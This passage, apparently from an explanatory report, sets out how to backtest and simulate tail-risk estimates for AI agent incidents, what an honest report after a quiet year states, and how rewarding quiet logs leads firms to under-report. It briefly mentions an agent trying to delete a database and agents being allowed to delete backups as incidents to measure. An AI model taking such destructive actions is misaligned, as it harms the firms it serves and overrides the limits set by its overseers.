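The results depend on which processes the analyst simulates. If the analyst does not think to simulate a shared failure, the table will not show how the estimator handles one. But readers can see which processes the analyst chose, and a critic who suspects another can add a row for it.

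### The procedure in steps

The following steps cover both the backtest and the simulation.

1. Fix the unit of time, the definition of a severe incident, the window length $N$, the VaR and ES levels and the estimators before looking at the results.
2. For each week $t$ after the first $N$, calculate the VaR and ES from the version of the log that existed at the end of week $t-1$. Using today's corrected log would give the estimator information it didn't have.
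3. Record the loss in week $t$, and set $I_t$ to 1 if it exceeds the VaR and to 0 otherwise.
4. Calculate $LR$, $LR_{\text{ind}}$ and $Z_2$. Treat zero times the logarithm of zero as zero, since a log without exceedances otherwise produces an error. If the log has no exceedances, report the independence test as uninformative instead of as a pass.
5. Simulate 10,000 logs from the distribution behind the stated estimates, calculate the same statistics for each, and find the share that look at least as bad as the real ones. That share is the p-value. The standard threshold of 3.84 assumes larger samples.
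6. Choose at least four processes, including independent weeks, bursts, a changing rate and failures shared between deployments. Give each a range of severe-incident rates that the log cannot rule out.
7. For each process, find the true VaR and ES from a formula or a simulation of several million weeks.
8. Simulate 10,000 logs of $N+1$ weeks from each process. Delete some incidents from the first $N$ weeks to imitate those that are late or never found, then run every estimator on what remains.
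9. Tabulate the share of quiet windows, the average estimate divided by the true value, the fifth percentile of that ratio, and how often the loss in the final week exceeded the VaR estimate.

If an estimator does badly under a process that the analyst can't rule out, the analyst should report that result next to the estimate.

### What an honest report states

An ES of $10,000, reported alone after a quiet year, is arithmetically correct but badly misleading. The firm could instead report the following, using results from earlier calculations.

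| Item | Statement after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| Window and exposure | 52 weeks and 52,000 agent tasks, with no recorded severe incident |
| Largest recorded loss | $10,000 in one week |
| 95% upper bound | 5.6% chance of a severe week, if weeks are independent |
| Clustering assumption | Not known from the log; bursts of four would raise the bound to 20% |
| Expected late reports | About 0.16 severe incidents, at a pooled rate of 2% a week |
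| Range across estimators | 97.5% ES of $10,000 from the log alone, and $390,000 to $753,000 with pooled data, if a severe week costs $1 million |

Reporting the largest recorded loss shows readers where the data stop. The figure for late reports comes from the earlier finding that 52 quiet weeks count as about 44, so eight weeks' worth of incidents may not have been reported yet. The wide range is useful because it shows that the estimate depends far more on which evidence is used than on which formula.

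### Whether to give a tail figure at all

*R-BED* permits VaR and ES only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Otherwise, assessors report bounds and a *stressed loss*, which is the loss in a stated severe but plausible scenario, with no probability attached. For residual risk, the risk that remains after tested safeguards, they must either give an upper bound or explicitly decline to estimate it. They must not implicitly treat it as zero. They must also set the acceptable failure rate before testing. The framework's author says that nobody has yet validated any of it empirically.

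The rule would prevent the worst outcome in the 52-week example, a stated ES of $10,000. But an insurer has to quote a premium and a bank has to hold some amount of capital, even if the distribution isn't defensible. The Basel Committee acknowledged the limits of backtesting but adopted it for banks, partly to give them an incentive to measure risk well. Refusing to estimate can also be counterproductive if decision-makers fall back on last year's losses, which were close to zero.

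The upper bound of 5.6% a week is a poor basis for a price because it is nearly three times the true rate. The combined estimate of 1.6%, from the firm's log and the pool, is much closer.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because *R-BED* treats expected loss separately from tail loss. An insurer that caps its payout can price a policy from an expected loss, state the outside evidence it used, and never publish a 99.9% VaR. A board deciding whether to let an agent delete backups can ask whether the firm would survive the stressed loss of $1 million. The rule is hardest to apply to capital requirements, which need a figure for the tail. For these, a range with its assumptions seems better than a single number or no estimate, and a regulator can require capital near the top of that range.

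### When a quiet log earns a reward

All of these checks assume that people keep recording incidents. If a quiet log brings a lower premium or wider permissions, they have a reason to stop recording them.

Workplace safety has the longest experience of this. *Rate-based* schemes reward workers for few reported injuries, while *behaviour-based* schemes reward actions such as suggesting improvements. According to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), a survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes and 14% had behaviour-based ones. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found little research on their effects, though several experts linked some schemes to lower reporting. Under-reporting also matters outside the firm, because the federal safety regulator uses injury records to decide where to inspect and insurers use them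 to set premiums.

The most telling evidence is a study of insurance premiums as a safety incentive on farms, described in the systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*. Injury claims fell, but claims for injuries causing 30 or more days of disability did not. If the farms had become safer, serious injuries should probably have fallen too. The pattern suggests that some farmers stopped reporting minor injuries, although it comes from one study and the review says only that it is consistent with underreporting.

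Under the same incentive, firms would first stop reporting near misses and minor incidents, the part of an AI log most useful for estimating severe risk after a quiet year. A firm will usually report a $1 million loss if the insurer will pay for it. Reporting that an agent tried and failed to delete a database brings no payment and might raise the firm's premium. The backtest would not detect the missing reports, because unrecorded losses cannot exceed a VaR. A fall in minor incidents without a fall in severe ones would be a warning sign, but a single firm has too few severe incidents to detect this pattern.

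Fear of liability has a similar effect. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems rarely work well for both learning and punishment. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Firms that expect lawsuits may also choose to keep fewer records, and regulators can prefer not to ask for reports that might make them look bad.

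NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. A similar system for American railways, modeled on NASA's, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would be more willing to join one.

An insurer or regulator can instead reward firms for looking for incidents. The US workplace regulator has recommended incentives for identifying hazards and investigating near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). For AI agents, an insurer could base a premium discount on how many staged failures appear in the firm's log, or on whether the firm lets an outsider read a random sample of runs. A firm would then lose money by recording less, and a firm with a quiet log would get the discount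 only if it had shown that it would have noticed an incident.
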